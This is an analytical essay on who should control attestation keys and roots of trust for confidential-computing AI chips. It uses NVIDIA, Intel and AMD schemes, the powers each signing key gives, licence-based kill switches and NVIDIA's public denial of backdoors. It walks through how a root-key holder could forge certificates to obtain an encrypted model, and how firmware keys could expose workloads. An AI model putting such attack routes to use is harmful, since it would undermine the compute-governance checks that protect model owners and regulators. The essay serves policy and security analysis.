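# Who should hold the attestation keys and roots of trust for verified AI compute

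## How a chip proves its identity and its software

In remote attestation, a device signs a statement of its identity and software state, and someone elsewhere checks it. Cloud customers use it before they send anything confidential to a rented machine, as evidence that the hardware is genuine and that nobody has swapped its software. AI governance researchers have also proposed using it to check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, which might cap the number of operations in a training run or require certain tests before a company deploys a model widely. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, lists security features built into AI chips among six ways in which states could check each other's compliance with such rules.

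Suppose two governments agree on such a cap, or a regulator accepts a company's declaration of what its data centre contains, and the evidence is a set of signed reports from the chips. Everyone involved must then agree on whose signature to accept. A checker can rely on a signature only as far as they have reason to trust the key that made it, and an organisation usually certifies that key with another key that it holds. At present that organisation is the chip maker. It could also be a national authority or an international body, or the chips' owners could hold their own keys without any outside party.

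### The parties to an attestation

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The private key makes the signature, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organisation. In a certificate chain, each key is used to sign the certificate for the key below it. The top key is a root of trust, which the checker accepts without further proof.

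The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, has published a general model of who does what. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe five main parties:

- The device (the "attester" in their vocabulary) produces evidence about itself.
- An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the device can produce such evidence honestly. The endorsement may be a certificate for a key that exists only inside the hardware.
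- A supplier of reference values, again typically the manufacturer, publishes fingerprints of approved software.
- The verifier compares the evidence with the endorsements and reference values, and states the result.
- The relying party acts on that result. It might release a decryption key, or record a data centre as compliant.

One organisation can fill several of these roles. The model also doesn't require the endorser to be the manufacturer. Birkholz and colleagues mention owners who run their own endorser so that a verifier accepts only the machines they own, rather than every machine the manufacturer has shipped. They also distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, a choice somebody makes about it. Cryptography can establish that a particular key signed a particular report, but whether a government should rely on that key is mostly a political question.

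A relying party can get the verifier's result in two ways. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the device sends its evidence to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to any number of relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and passes it to a verifier it trusts. Under a treaty, the passport model would require all parties to accept one verifier's signature. With the background-check model, each state could use its own verifier, but all the verifiers would still depend on the same endorser.

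### One attestation of an NVIDIA GPU

NVIDIA's GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that run much of today's large-scale AI) are a working example. NVIDIA has not published a full specification of the mechanism. Much of what outsiders know comes from Gu, Valdez and colleagues, who intercepted the traffic between NVIDIA's software and an H100 GPU and matched it against patents and company talks (*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2026).

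The attestation is part of confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while it is being processed, so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The customer's work runs in a confidential virtual machine, an area of the processor and its memory that the hardware isolates from the rest of the server. The GPU joins that area after it passes the following sequence of checks.

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into fuses on the silicon, a different one for each GPU, and signs a certificate for it.
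2. At start-up, a program in permanent memory begins a chain of loading steps. The GPU loads firmware only if it carries a valid signature from NVIDIA's firmware-signing key. It also takes measurements of the firmware, which are cryptographic fingerprints, and mixes them with the fused secret to derive another key pair. The private half is the device key, with which the GPU signs its reports. Different firmware should therefore yield a different device key.
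3. The verifier collects five certificates. Two come from the GPU and three from NVIDIA's driver software. It throws away the root certificate that the driver supplied and puts its own copy in its place, because an attacker who controlled the driver could otherwise supply a forged root. Then it checks the chain link by link.
4. For each certificate the verifier asks an NVIDIA service about revocation, that is, whether NVIDIA has declared the certificate no longer valid.
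5. The verifier sends a fresh random number as a challenge, and the GPU must include that number in its report. A recording of last month's good report would fail here.
6. The GPU returns the report, signed with the device key. It contains 64 records, each with the fingerprint of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting, and a block of data that identifies the firmware and driver versions.
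7. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's reference values for those versions. The files have a certificate chain of their own, which the verifier also checks against a local root. It then compares the measurements with the permitted values, and a mismatch means that the GPU is not in the expected state.
8. If everything passes, the verifier states the result, and the user can switch the GPU into its ready state. A remote verifier signs the result so that others can rely on it.

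NVIDIA supplies every part of the check except the random number: the root, the certificates, the answers about revocation and the list of approved fingerprints.

Gu and colleagues could not settle every detail. For example, according to NVIDIA's patents, one security processor on the chip signs reports, but according to a company talk, a different one does. The researchers judge that the difference does not affect security, since both processors are inside the trusted boundary. Still, even the outsiders best placed to audit the mechanism have to infer parts of it.

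### Three NVIDIA services and a second manufacturer

NVIDIA runs three online services that support this sequence. The Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) service supplies the signed files of reference values used in step 7. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) service answers the revocation queries of step 4. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) is a complete verifier in the cloud. A customer sends it the GPU's evidence, and it checks the evidence and returns a signed token. According to NVIDIA's introduction to the service, NRAS itself runs in an attested enclave, and the company collects the IP address and the unique identity of each GPU and deletes the data when it no longer needs them.

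A customer can also run the verifier locally. NVIDIA's *GPU Operator with Confidential Containers and Kata* describes a set-up in which the verifier runs inside the customer's own virtual machine before any application starts. A local verifier replaces the call to NRAS but still depends on NVIDIA for reference values and certificate status, according to Intel's documentation for its verification service, Trust Authority (Intel, 2026).

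A local check may satisfy the customer who ran it, but a regulator has little reason to trust a result from a machine that the inspected party controls. The regulator would also need attestation of that machine, or would have to obtain the GPU's raw report and check it independently. A token from NRAS, by contrast, can be passed to anyone who accepts NVIDIA's signature.

A relying party needs a report on the CPU as well as NVIDIA's signature, because a GPU cannot provide confidential computing by itself. The customer's code and data start out in a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD CPU, and that virtual machine also configures the GPU. Gu and colleagues point out that anyone who breaks into the virtual machine has in effect broken the GPU's protection too.

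Intel's service collects evidence from both chips, checks the processor's part and forwards the GPU's part to NRAS. It then checks the certificate on NRAS's reply and embeds NVIDIA's result in a token that Intel signs. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel issues no token, and if NRAS is slow, the random challenge may expire before the request completes. A relying party that accepts this single token therefore depends on two American companies, each with its own keys, and on a live connection to NVIDIA's service.

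### What a report establishes, and the proposal to extend it

According to NVIDIA's overview of its attestation services, a successful check shows that the hardware is genuine, runs authentic NVIDIA firmware, and is operating in a secure, isolated mode before sensitive data arrive. A sample result in Intel's documentation gives each GPU's model and unique serial identifier, confirms that debugging is off and secure boot is on, and lists the driver and firmware versions and the outcome of each certificate check. In the sample, the certificates on the reference values expire in late 2027, but the GPU's certificate chain runs until 31 December 9999, so revocation is the only practical way to end the chain's validity.

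Authentic firmware is not necessarily safe, because approved firmware can contain undiscovered flaws. When Gu and colleagues scanned an H100 in protected mode, 1,042 register fields (small storage locations that control the chip or show its status) still returned values to the untrusted host computer. That is 0.02% of the total, and NVIDIA had not documented what most of the chip's registers do. The protection also depends on nobody opening the chip package and probing the silicon. This matters more when the chip's owner is the party under inspection and might try to extract its keys.

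The larger gap is that the GPU's part of the result does not identify a model or count operations. Two GPUs with the same driver, firmware and settings should produce matching measurements even if one has spent a month on a prohibited training run and the other on weather forecasts. A report also contains nothing about chips that the owner never declared, since a verifier cannot challenge a device it does not know about.

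Baker and colleagues discuss hardware-backed workload certificates as a way to close the first of these gaps, at least for declared chips. A workload certificate would be a signed statement about what a chip computed, and it would build on ordinary attestation. In the IETF model, each layer of software measures the next one before starting it: the permanent boot code measures the bootloader, the bootloader measures the operating system's core, and that core can measure an application. To produce a workload certificate, the chip would first attest to system software whose behaviour the inspectors know. That software has access to the programs that the GPU executes and the contents of its memory, so it could log traces of the activity and tie them to particular code, data and models. Inspectors could then compare the log with the owner's declaration, for example to check whether total computation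 stayed under a cap or whether the deployed model is the one that passed the required tests. The analysis would have to keep the model and data secret.

The difficult step is getting from verified system software to a verified workload. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. Even with system software that everyone can check, inspectors need a way to establish what the workload code does and where the model and data are, including when the owner tries to disguise them. Fingerprints work well for firmware because NVIDIA issues a limited number of versions and publishes the correct value for each. A laboratory's own training code changes constantly and is often a trade secret, so no public list of approved fingerprints could cover it. Inspectors would have to interpret the behaviour of code whose author may want to mislead them.

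There are hardware problems too. Baker and colleagues call for a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design, and for open, heavily vetted designs for secure boot and confidential computing, which the leading chip makers would then have to adopt. They expect on-chip verification to remain open to circumvention until this work has made substantial progress. Their paper has not been formally peer reviewed, but this judgement is easier to credit because it counts against the readiness of their own proposal. Workload certificates would also require some party to approve the logging software and publish its reference values, a job nobody holds today.

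### From one GPU to a rack

Baker and colleagues are concerned with the use of thousands of chips over several months, but NVIDIA's confidential computing started with a single GPU per virtual machine. NVIDIA opened a private preview for the H100 in July 2023, and the single-GPU limit still applied when it later announced general availability. Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) reported in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* that support for multiple GPUs was disabled in the release they studied. Such claims are common in papers from 2025 but are now out of date.

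NVIDIA introduced a mode for the H100 and H200 called Protected PCIe, after the connection between processor and GPU. It places eight GPUs and the four switches that connect them in one confidential virtual machine, and the attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs. But in this mode NVLink, the fast connection between the GPUs, carries data unencrypted, so an attacker who could tap those links inside the server might read or alter the data.

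Blackwell, the next generation, has hardware to encrypt NVLink traffic, but the software to use it came later. NVIDIA's release notes for driver version 580 list confidential computing on the Blackwell B200 for one GPU per virtual machine. *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a thread on the company's developer forum, contains a promise of NVLink encryption for the B200 in a forthcoming release and a later report from a user who had eight-GPU systems working with version 590. One user's report is weak evidence for a security property, but it is consistent with Intel's documentation of June 2026, which supports attestation of up to eight H100 or B200 GPUs in a single request and shows version 590 in its sample. According to Gu and colleagues, data between processor and GPU still had to pass, encrypted, through a shared buffer outside the protected memory in version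 590, because Linux was only beginning to support direct protected access in early 2026.

With Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, the protected unit grows to an entire rack, and NVIDIA describes the platform as the first rack-scale trusted execution environment. VentureBeat reported after the January 2026 announcement that the NVL72 model encrypts every connection across 72 GPUs and 36 processors. The platform had entered production by June, according to Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*. These accounts rest on NVIDIA's description, and Gu and colleagues' experiments, which found metadata leaks in the older design, used a single H100. The programme of CC Summit (2026), a confidential-computing conference held that June, still listed attesting dozens of GPUs, processors and switches as one trusted system among the challenges for a talk on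 NVIDIA's infrastructure.

The IETF model calls such a system a composite device, in which a lead component gathers evidence from the others and adds a report on how they fit together. A training cluster may contain many racks, however, and the services in use today work with smaller groups. At eight GPUs per request, a cluster of 8,000 B200s would need a thousand requests for one complete check. The answers would establish that the GPUs were genuine and running approved firmware, but not whether they were working on one training run or on a thousand unrelated jobs, which must be known to enforce a cap on the size of training runs.

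## What each signing key lets its holder do

NVIDIA signs almost everything that an attestation of its GPUs relies on. These signatures do different things, and each could come from a different organisation, so whether a company, a ministry or an international agency should hold a key depends on which key it is.

There are six to keep apart:

- The certifying root signs the certificates that identify genuine devices, either directly or through intermediate keys.
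- The firmware-signing key signs the low-level software that a chip will agree to load.
- The reference-value key signs the lists of approved fingerprints.
- The revocation key signs the answers to queries about whether a certificate is still valid.
- The results-signing key signs the verifier's conclusion that a device passed or failed.
- The operating-licence key signs the expiring permission without which a suitably designed chip stops or slows down.

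NVIDIA's attestation uses all of these keys except the licence key, which belongs to a proposed mechanism. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates chips that stop working without a licence as still needing research and development.

The list is slightly simplified, because one entry can stand for a family of keys. *Part II* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study of add-on hardware that would check and enforce rules on AI chips, points out that each accelerator has components from several manufacturers, typically with their own firmware. The table assumes that the holder has one key and no other special access.

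| Key | Can the holder read workloads? | Can the holder certify falsely? | Can the holder deny service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifying root | Not directly, but a false certificate can lead to reading if the holder also has other access | Yes: a fake or altered device can pass as genuine | Partly: the holder can refuse to certify new chips |
| Firmware-signing key | Yes, once a chip loads firmware written for that purpose | Yes, if the new firmware falsifies reports and verifiers accept its fingerprint | Yes: by signing firmware that disables chips, or by withholding security fixes |
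| Reference-value key | No, but the holder can approve firmware that leaks data | Yes, about software; a fake chip would still fail | Yes: without reference values the check fails |
| Revocation key | No | Only by reporting a compromised certificate as valid | Yes: others stop trusting the chip, which keeps running |
| Results-signing key | Not directly, but a false pass can lead to reading in the same way as a false certificate | Yes, to everyone who accepts the holder's results | Yes: by issuing a failure, or nothing |
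| Operating-licence key | No | No, unless others treat a licence as proof of compliance | Yes: the chip itself stops or slows down |

Only the firmware-signing key gives its holder a direct way to read workloads, but every key gives some power to deny service. A state worried mainly about espionage should therefore focus on different rows of the table than one worried mainly about being cut off.

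"Reading" here means seeing the model, the code or the data. The services behind the keys also collect information about who is using which chip. NVIDIA's privacy notice for its reference-value service covers IP addresses and GPU identities, which its remote verifier also collects. A government might consider the location and size of its AI clusters sensitive even if nobody could see what they were computing.

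### From a false certificate to a readable model

The certifying root's private key is used only to make signatures, and nobody encrypts data to the root. Other keys protect the traffic between a customer's virtual machine and an NVIDIA GPU. Gu and colleagues describe how the driver and a processor on the GPU negotiate a fresh master key for the session and derive the rest from it. Someone who had recorded that traffic and later obtained the root key could not decrypt the recording with that key.

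The root matters for confidentiality because other people use attestation to decide where to send their secrets. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, a model developer distributes an encrypted model and writes a policy for releasing the decryption key. A key-management service releases the key only to a workload whose attestation evidence matches the policy.

Suppose the holder of the root key wants to obtain the model. The holder creates a new key pair outside any GPU and signs a certificate that presents it as a genuine GPU's device key. A report signed with that key can contain the correct random challenge and the fingerprints of approved firmware, even though no such firmware is running. The check passes because the signatures lead back to the right root and the fingerprints match. If the policy accepts any genuine device, the service may then release the model's key to a machine that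 offers no protection. Birkholz and colleagues warn more generally that an attacker can forge evidence after getting the manufacturer's endorsement for a key the attacker controls.

A false verification result can have the same effect as a false certificate. NVIDIA's instructions for one type of deployment configure the customer's key broker, a program called Trustee, to use NVIDIA's remote verifier to evaluate the evidence. If a broker relies on the verifier's result, one signed false result can cause it to release a secret, even if the holder of the certifying root has done nothing wrong.

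The forger needs more than a signing key, though:

- The encrypted model files. The decryption key is useless without them.
- A way to submit the request. The key-release service may answer only known customers or machines on an approved network.
- Acceptable evidence from the CPU. A sensible policy also checks the confidential virtual machine, and an Intel or AMD root certifies that part. The forger would need a second false certificate, or enough control of a server to connect the impostor device to a genuine virtual machine.
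- A policy broad enough to admit the impostor.

A cloud operator may have the files and control the server, but the chip maker holds the root. The chip maker normally has neither the files nor a place in the customer's network. Together they could do things that neither could do alone, and a government with legal power over both might be able to make them cooperate. The location of the root and the location of the data centre therefore have to be considered together.

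A customer can change the breadth of the policy more easily than the other conditions. A model developer could accept only a fixed list of GPUs, just as an owner can run an endorser that vouches only for its own machines. The developer should list the GPUs' public keys rather than their serial numbers, because the holder of the root could put an existing serial number on a new certificate. The list still fails if somebody has kept copies of the matching private keys, which is possible when a manufacturer generates keys outside the chip and then copies them in. If the chip generates its own key and never releases the private half, the manufacturer has no copy, and the remaining task is to make sure the certificate contains the right public key.

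For a regulator or treaty partner, the false report may be harmful in itself. A state could use a false certificate to pass off altered chips as standard ones without access to anyone's encrypted model. A cloud customer can therefore take much more reassurance from the list of further conditions than an inspector can.

### Why firmware is the more direct route

The holder of the firmware-signing key can target data already inside a genuine chip, without tricking anyone into sending it to an impostor. The chip must process the data unencrypted, and firmware controls much of what happens inside the chip. Petrie and Aarne cite a description of one NVIDIA management processor as having full access to the GPU, including its memory controllers.

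The H100's design makes this more important. Gu and colleagues found that its confidential mode protects the memory inside the GPU package with access controls rather than encryption. NVIDIA treats attacks that open the package as impractical, which may be a fair judgement about outsiders. But software with enough privilege inside the chip can reach that memory without opening the package, and the firmware signature keeps unauthorised software from gaining that privilege.

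A holder who wanted to abuse the key would still face three obstacles. They would have to get the altered firmware onto the chip, either through the owner's normal updates or with help from someone who controls the machine. They would also have to get the data out, which is harder in an isolated data centre. Finally, the altered firmware has its own fingerprint, so a verifier should see that it doesn't match the reference values.

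The third obstacle disappears if the same organisation signs the reference values, because it can add the altered version to the approved list. NVIDIA produces its reference values in the same process that builds the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware, so one company currently both writes the software and declares it correct. An independent organisation could sign the list instead, but its signature would add little if it only copied the fingerprints NVIDIA supplied. It would have to examine the source code and confirm that this code produces the released firmware. NVIDIA says high-assurance deployments may still require source review, third-party audit and evidence of reproducible builds.

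The holder of the firmware key has power over chip owners even when it uses the key honestly. Petrie and Aarne describe rollback protection, which prevents a chip from returning to firmware older than a stored version number. This stops an attacker from reinstalling a version with a known flaw. But an owner who accepts an update and later distrusts it may be able to replace it only with another version signed by the same holder.

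Physical attacks can sometimes make a chip accept unsigned firmware, bypassing the firmware check without the key. Taking the key away from a distrusted holder would remove the easiest way past the check, but the chip would still need protection from anyone with physical access.

### A chip nobody trusts and a chip that stops

Denial of service can mean two things here. If a verifier refuses to pass a chip, or the holder of the revocation key revokes its certificate, the chip still computes, but a developer might not release a model to it and an inspector might not count it as compliant. If the holder of a licence key withholds a renewal, the chip stops or slows down for everyone, including its owner.

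The harm from a revocation depends on how many people require attestation. A laboratory that trains its own model on its own chips, with confidential computing switched off, might not notice. A company that sells confidential AI services could lose its business, because it would no longer receive its customers' keys. NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that a user whose GPU certificate chain has been revoked stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement, but the owner can ignore this advice.

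This can happen without a revocation. In the model of Birkholz and colleagues, a relying party starts by assuming that a device is not compliant, so a verifier's failure to respond has much the same effect as a refusal. Missing or invalid reference values also cause errors, according to NVIDIA's general troubleshooting guide. Some of the power lies outside the signing keys. NVIDIA announced that from 15 August 2025 its reference-value, revocation and remote verification services would require an access credential, which users create through an NVIDIA account. It gave reliability and security as its reasons, but an organisation that controls accounts can refuse one without revoking any certificate.

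The second kind needs a chip designed for it. Baker and colleagues describe chips that would reduce their own performance unless they received periodic confirmation of compliance signed by the inspecting party. In a RAND scheme that Ansari summarises, a GPU whose licence had expired would run at 1% of its normal performance. Ansari compares the scheme with Intel On Demand, through which Intel already sells access to processor features in this way. That precedent makes the basic idea plausible, but a state trying to defeat the lock would be a much harder opponent than a paying customer who wants an extra feature.

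A licence would not end everything at once. Suppose that an operator has 100,000 chips on 90-day licences, that the renewal dates fall evenly across the 90 days, and that the holder stops issuing renewals today. Each day 100,000 ÷ 90 licences run out, or about 1,111. After *t* days, for any *t* up to 90, the number of stopped chips is

100,000 × *t* ÷ 90.

| Days since the last renewal | Chips stopped | Chips still running |
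|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1,111 | about 98,889 |
| 18 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 45 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 90 | 100,000 | 0 |

The practical damage could come before the halfway point. A training run that needed at least 80,000 chips would have too few after day 18, while small jobs could move to chips that were still running. If an expired licence cut a chip's performance to 1% of normal instead of stopping it, the whole fleet would have the nominal capacity of 1,000 normal chips on day 90.

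Spreading the licences' expiry dates evenly makes the decline gradual. With 30-day licences, about 3,333 chips would stop each day, and the last would stop on day 30. If all the licences expired on the same date, every chip would keep running until then, and the operator would lose them all at once.

If the holder revoked a certificate that all 100,000 chips depended on, the chips could all fail their next attestation, perhaps on the same day, but they would keep computing. This could be worse than the first weeks of a licence cut-off for a cloud provider whose customers insist on attestation, but it might hardly matter to a military laboratory with no outside customers.

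The boundary between the two kinds is also a design choice. Birkholz and colleagues describe a watchdog, a protected timer that restarts a device unless it receives regular, fresh attestation results. It is meant to recover a device from malware that has blocked updates. But attestation becomes control over the device as soon as somebody connects the result to a mechanism like this. Anyone negotiating over "attestation only" should check that no such connection exists.

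### How design can shrink each power

Local checking reduces the power of the results-signing key. If a regulator runs its own verifier, nobody else's signed result can mislead it, and an outage at a company's service doesn't automatically stop the regulator's work. It would still need NVIDIA's reference values and certificate status, as the local verifier in Intel's service does. NVIDIA ranks its own service highest in the title of *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*, and argues elsewhere that reference values are safer outside customer infrastructure that may be compromised. That argument is weaker when the verifier is in a regulator's own building.

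Stored copies limit what a key holder can withdraw. A verifier with a copy of a signed file of reference values can keep checking the firmware versions it lists, even if the server that supplied the file goes offline. The copy works only for a limited time, because NVIDIA's tools treat an expired certificate as an error. A verifier also has to decide what to do when it can't get fresh revocation answers. Rejecting every chip would still let the revocation service's operator block verification by withholding answers, while relying on an old answer risks accepting a recently stolen key. A treaty could set how long old answers remain acceptable, and the right length would depend on whether the parties feared key theft or a cut-off more.

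Device keys can also be stored. Petrie and Aarne describe a local table of public keys, normally supplied by the manufacturer, that lets chips identify each other without an online service. They suggest that, for use between states, each party monitoring the manufacturing process publish its own table so that third parties can compare them. A false entry in one table would show up as a disagreement with the others. The tables protect against outages, and they also mean that the certifying root is no longer the only evidence that a chip is genuine.

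Giving the keys to different holders makes it harder for anyone to get the most dangerous combinations. The firmware key is most dangerous together with the reference-value key, since the holder of both can write altered firmware and approve it. It is also dangerous together with the licence key. In the scheme that Petrie and Aarne describe, each licence can specify a minimum firmware version, so that operators can't ignore updates indefinitely. A holder of both keys could write new firmware and stop any chip that didn't install it. If the keys had different holders, the two would have to cooperate to do this.

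Verifiers can enforce this separation in software. In the model of Birkholz and colleagues, a verifier can store a trusted key with data that limits what the key is authoritative about. It could then accept one organisation's signature on certificates but reject that organisation's signature on a list of approved firmware. Formally separating the keys achieves little if the verifier trusts every key for every purpose, or if the same administrators operate all of them. According to NVIDIA's threat model, confidential computing doesn't protect against a compromised attestation or key-release administrator.

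Splitting the keys among organisations helps against spying and false certification but can make denial easier. If a chip needs valid signatures from four organisations before anyone trusts it, false approval may require several of them to cooperate, but any one of them can block approval. Protecting against denial requires either a second source of reference values or a quorum signature, which remains possible when some holders refuse to sign. Petrie and Aarne propose quorum signatures for updates and would allow the number of approvals to vary by type of update. They also note that an update could change the approval rules themselves, so the strictest requirement ought to apply to such updates.

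The most drastic way to limit the licence key is to omit it. For attestation alone, Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates sufficient, because the attestation report shows which set of rules a chip is running and the relying party can draw its own conclusion. The hardware can also be simpler, because verification needs only an enclosure that reveals tampering, while a guarantee about future use needs one that disables the chip before an attacker gets in. Without licences, however, the parties give up control over undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues value licences partly because an undeclared data centre would soon become useless without renewals.

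One proposed intermediate arrangement would let the inspected state keep a small number of its own chips authorised to approve licences. The inspecting party would know about these chips and monitor all communication with them, so the inspected state could renew its own licences, but not secretly. Losing these chips to sabotage would be serious, so the inspected state might keep backups in highly secure locations.

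If the parties do want an outside licence key, they can limit how much performance its holder can take away. Petrie and Aarne describe an irrevocable baseline, a reduced level of performance that a chip keeps whatever the licence holder decides. A baseline of 50% would leave the operator in the example with the equivalent of 50,000 chips after day 90. That might make the licence acceptable to a state that fears a cut-off, but it might also leave a violator with enough capacity to carry on. A very low baseline would barely protect the operator. A baseline at any level also creates a security problem, because the software behind it must be beyond the licence holder's control, so nobody can repair a flaw in it without the users' cooperation.

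## The case for chip makers holding the roots

Supporters of leaving the roots with chip makers start from the fact that someone has to put a key into each chip, and the maker is present when that happens. They add that makers already run a working system and would lose business if they abused it, and that nobody would have to trust a government.

### From NVIDIA's headquarters to the factory

NVIDIA's clearest public account of its key hierarchy covers the switch trays in its racks, which hold networking chips, and not the GPUs. Each tray contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that stores keys. NVIDIA's *TPM Certificates* (2026) lists four levels:

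| Level | Key | Who certifies it | Where it is kept or used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NVIDIA identity root | Itself | A service called ISS ORCA |
| 2 | Intermediate authority for TPM identities | Level 1 | A system called ISS DLM at NVIDIA's headquarters |
| 3 | Provisioning authority | Level 2 | Manufacturing facilities, with several instances for each |
| 4 | Attestation key of one tray | Level 3 | That tray's TPM |

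The levels let NVIDIA keep the root away from the production line, where new devices constantly need certificates. They also limit the damage from a theft. A thief who copied a provisioning authority's key could certify fake trays, and NVIDIA would have to revoke that authority, along with every genuine tray it had certified. Each facility has several provisioning authorities, so each revocation affects fewer trays.

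A state that worries about who controls the root should also ask about level 3. Contract manufacturers, many of them in Asia, build much of NVIDIA's equipment, so some provisioning keys are probably in use outside the United States. A false certificate signed with a factory key would chain to the root just as a genuine one does.

The H100 GPU has a similar chain. Gu and colleagues found root, model, provisioner, device identity and attestation certificates. The identity key fused into the chip signs the attestation certificate, so the chip itself certifies the key that signs its reports.

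Gu and colleagues' account leaves open whether the chip generated its own secret or NVIDIA kept a copy. Only one security processor on the finished chip can read the fused key, but that restriction doesn't cover the factory equipment that wrote the fuses. Retained copies would defeat even a fixed list of accepted GPUs.

Some boards also carry a separate controller that checks the GPU's first firmware before it runs. Gu and colleagues identify it as a part made by Microchip, another American company. NVIDIA calls this kind of component an external root of trust. According to NVIDIA's *eRoT (External Root of Trust)* (2026), all such components have certificates that lead to an NVIDIA root, and attestation certificates from anyone else "are not supported". So including another manufacturer's chip in the boot sequence doesn't add a second certificate root.

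NVIDIA is more flexible with its network hardware. NVIDIA's *ConnectX-9 Certificates* describes a network card that keeps NVIDIA's certificate chain in one slot and lets customers put their own chains in others. NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Certificates* describes the same option for a data-processing card. A specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data-centre hardware, defines a "PKI owner" (PKI stands for public key infrastructure) as any entity that issues identity certificates leading to its own root. The restriction on external roots of trust therefore looks more like a product decision than a technical necessity.

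The network products also have a separate chain for reference values. NVIDIA's *COSE Validation* describes a root, an intermediate authority for each product and a key that signs the reference value files. NVIDIA could in principle let another organisation sign reference values without moving the keys that identify devices.

### Who keeps the secrets at Intel and AMD

Intel and AMD each run a hierarchy that ends at the company's own root. Attestation for TDX, Intel's technology for confidential virtual machines, builds on an older design, SGX. In SGX, Intel generates one of the processor's secrets in its own facility and keeps a copy so that it can later recognise the processor and certify its keys. Intel says it does not keep a second secret, which protects stored data.

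On an AMD server processor, the key that signs reports depends on a secret in the chip and on the firmware version, so it changes after a security update. AMD runs a public server that supplies a certificate for each version. This suggests that AMD keeps the secret or something derived from it, because it could hardly certify keys for firmware written after the chip left the factory otherwise. If so, buying from AMD does not avoid the problem of retained copies.

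Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all more open about checking reports than about certifying devices. In *Seamless Attestation of Intel® TDX and NVIDIA H100 TEEs*, Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues list verification services for Intel processors run by Intel, cloud providers, independent software companies and customers. AMD publishes what a customer needs to write a verifier, and NVIDIA offers one that customers can run locally, though it still needs NVIDIA's online services. A regulator could therefore check all three makers' chips with its own staff and machines, but it would still have to rely on each maker to certify which chips are genuine.

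### Why the makers might be the right holders

Manufacturing a chip gives its maker a strong claim to certify it, but a weaker claim to be the only certifier. To certify a new chip, an outside authority would need to know that the public key belongs to that chip, and the maker can establish this most easily, on the production line. Once the maker has done so, another organisation can also certify the key, using the spare certificate slots that exist for this purpose.

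The need to repair flaws is a better argument for the makers. Gu and colleagues cite a long series of attacks on AMD's and Intel's confidential virtual machines that required timely firmware and microcode updates. They reported their own findings about the H100 to NVIDIA's security response team, since nobody else could fix the flaws. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Signing a message using private key on GPU without restricting/interrupting workloads*, all firmware on the GPU must be written by NVIDIA. An international agency that held the firmware-signing key would still depend on NVIDIA's engineers to write each repair, and chips would stay vulnerable while the agency reviewed it. This supports leaving the firmware key with the maker, perhaps with a second signature from someone else. It is a weaker argument for leaving the certifying root with the maker, because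 NVIDIA doesn't need that root to write a patch.

NVIDIA also has money at stake. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* promises organisations full control over their AI workloads on three generations of chips. A single proven case of NVIDIA reading a customer's model could ruin that product and damage sales of ordinary GPUs. This is a serious safeguard for customers, but a weaker one for inspectors, because under a treaty or a licensing rule the customer is the party under inspection. A cloud company that orders 100,000 GPUs is worth far more to NVIDIA than an inspectorate, which buys none. NVIDIA would still risk its reputation by certifying falsely for a large buyer, but it would also have a commercial reason to do so.

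Supporters can also point to a system already in daily use. In 2023, Yeluri and colleagues described attestation of an Intel processor together with one type of GPU as a product planned for 2024. By August 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) treated a combined Intel and NVIDIA check as the normal arrangement on the newer Blackwell chips, with encrypted links between the GPUs. An international root, by contrast, would have to start with negotiations over where to keep the key.

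At present, the maker has fairly little to do once a job has started. NVIDIA describes the attestation handshake as typically a one-time event at start-up, so a failure of its services an hour later needn't interrupt the job. Yeluri and colleagues note that customers can also require periodic checks. A treaty would probably require them, since inspectors care about what happens throughout a months-long training run. Governments that relied on makers' roots would then give the makers more influence over running machines than most cloud customers give them now.

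The last argument is that nobody has to trust a state. Two companies from hostile countries can both rent NVIDIA hardware and check it against the same root, without a treaty or either government's permission. They depend on a supplier they have already chosen and whose incentives they can see.

### NVIDIA's statement against kill switches

In the summer of 2025 NVIDIA had to defend this position in public. China's cyberspace regulator summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a report of the meeting in which the regulator said American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's chips could track their location and be shut down remotely.

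NVIDIA responded with *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, a post denying that its GPUs contain any of the three. David Reber, the company's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official, stressed this denial in the post, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that NVIDIA published the post in English and Chinese. The post was also aimed at American readers, since some US policymakers wanted chips with tracking or disabling features.

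NVIDIA's objections to a built-in means of disabling chips are mostly about security. Such a mechanism is a single point of failure, and hostile actors would try to take it over. NVIDIA's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to provide strong encryption while keeping access for itself by holding copies of the keys, an arrangement called key escrow. Researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, and the existence of government access undermined users' confidence. NVIDIA rejects the comparison with a phone's remote-wipe feature, because the phone's owner controls that feature and can choose not to use it. It instead compares the mechanism to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

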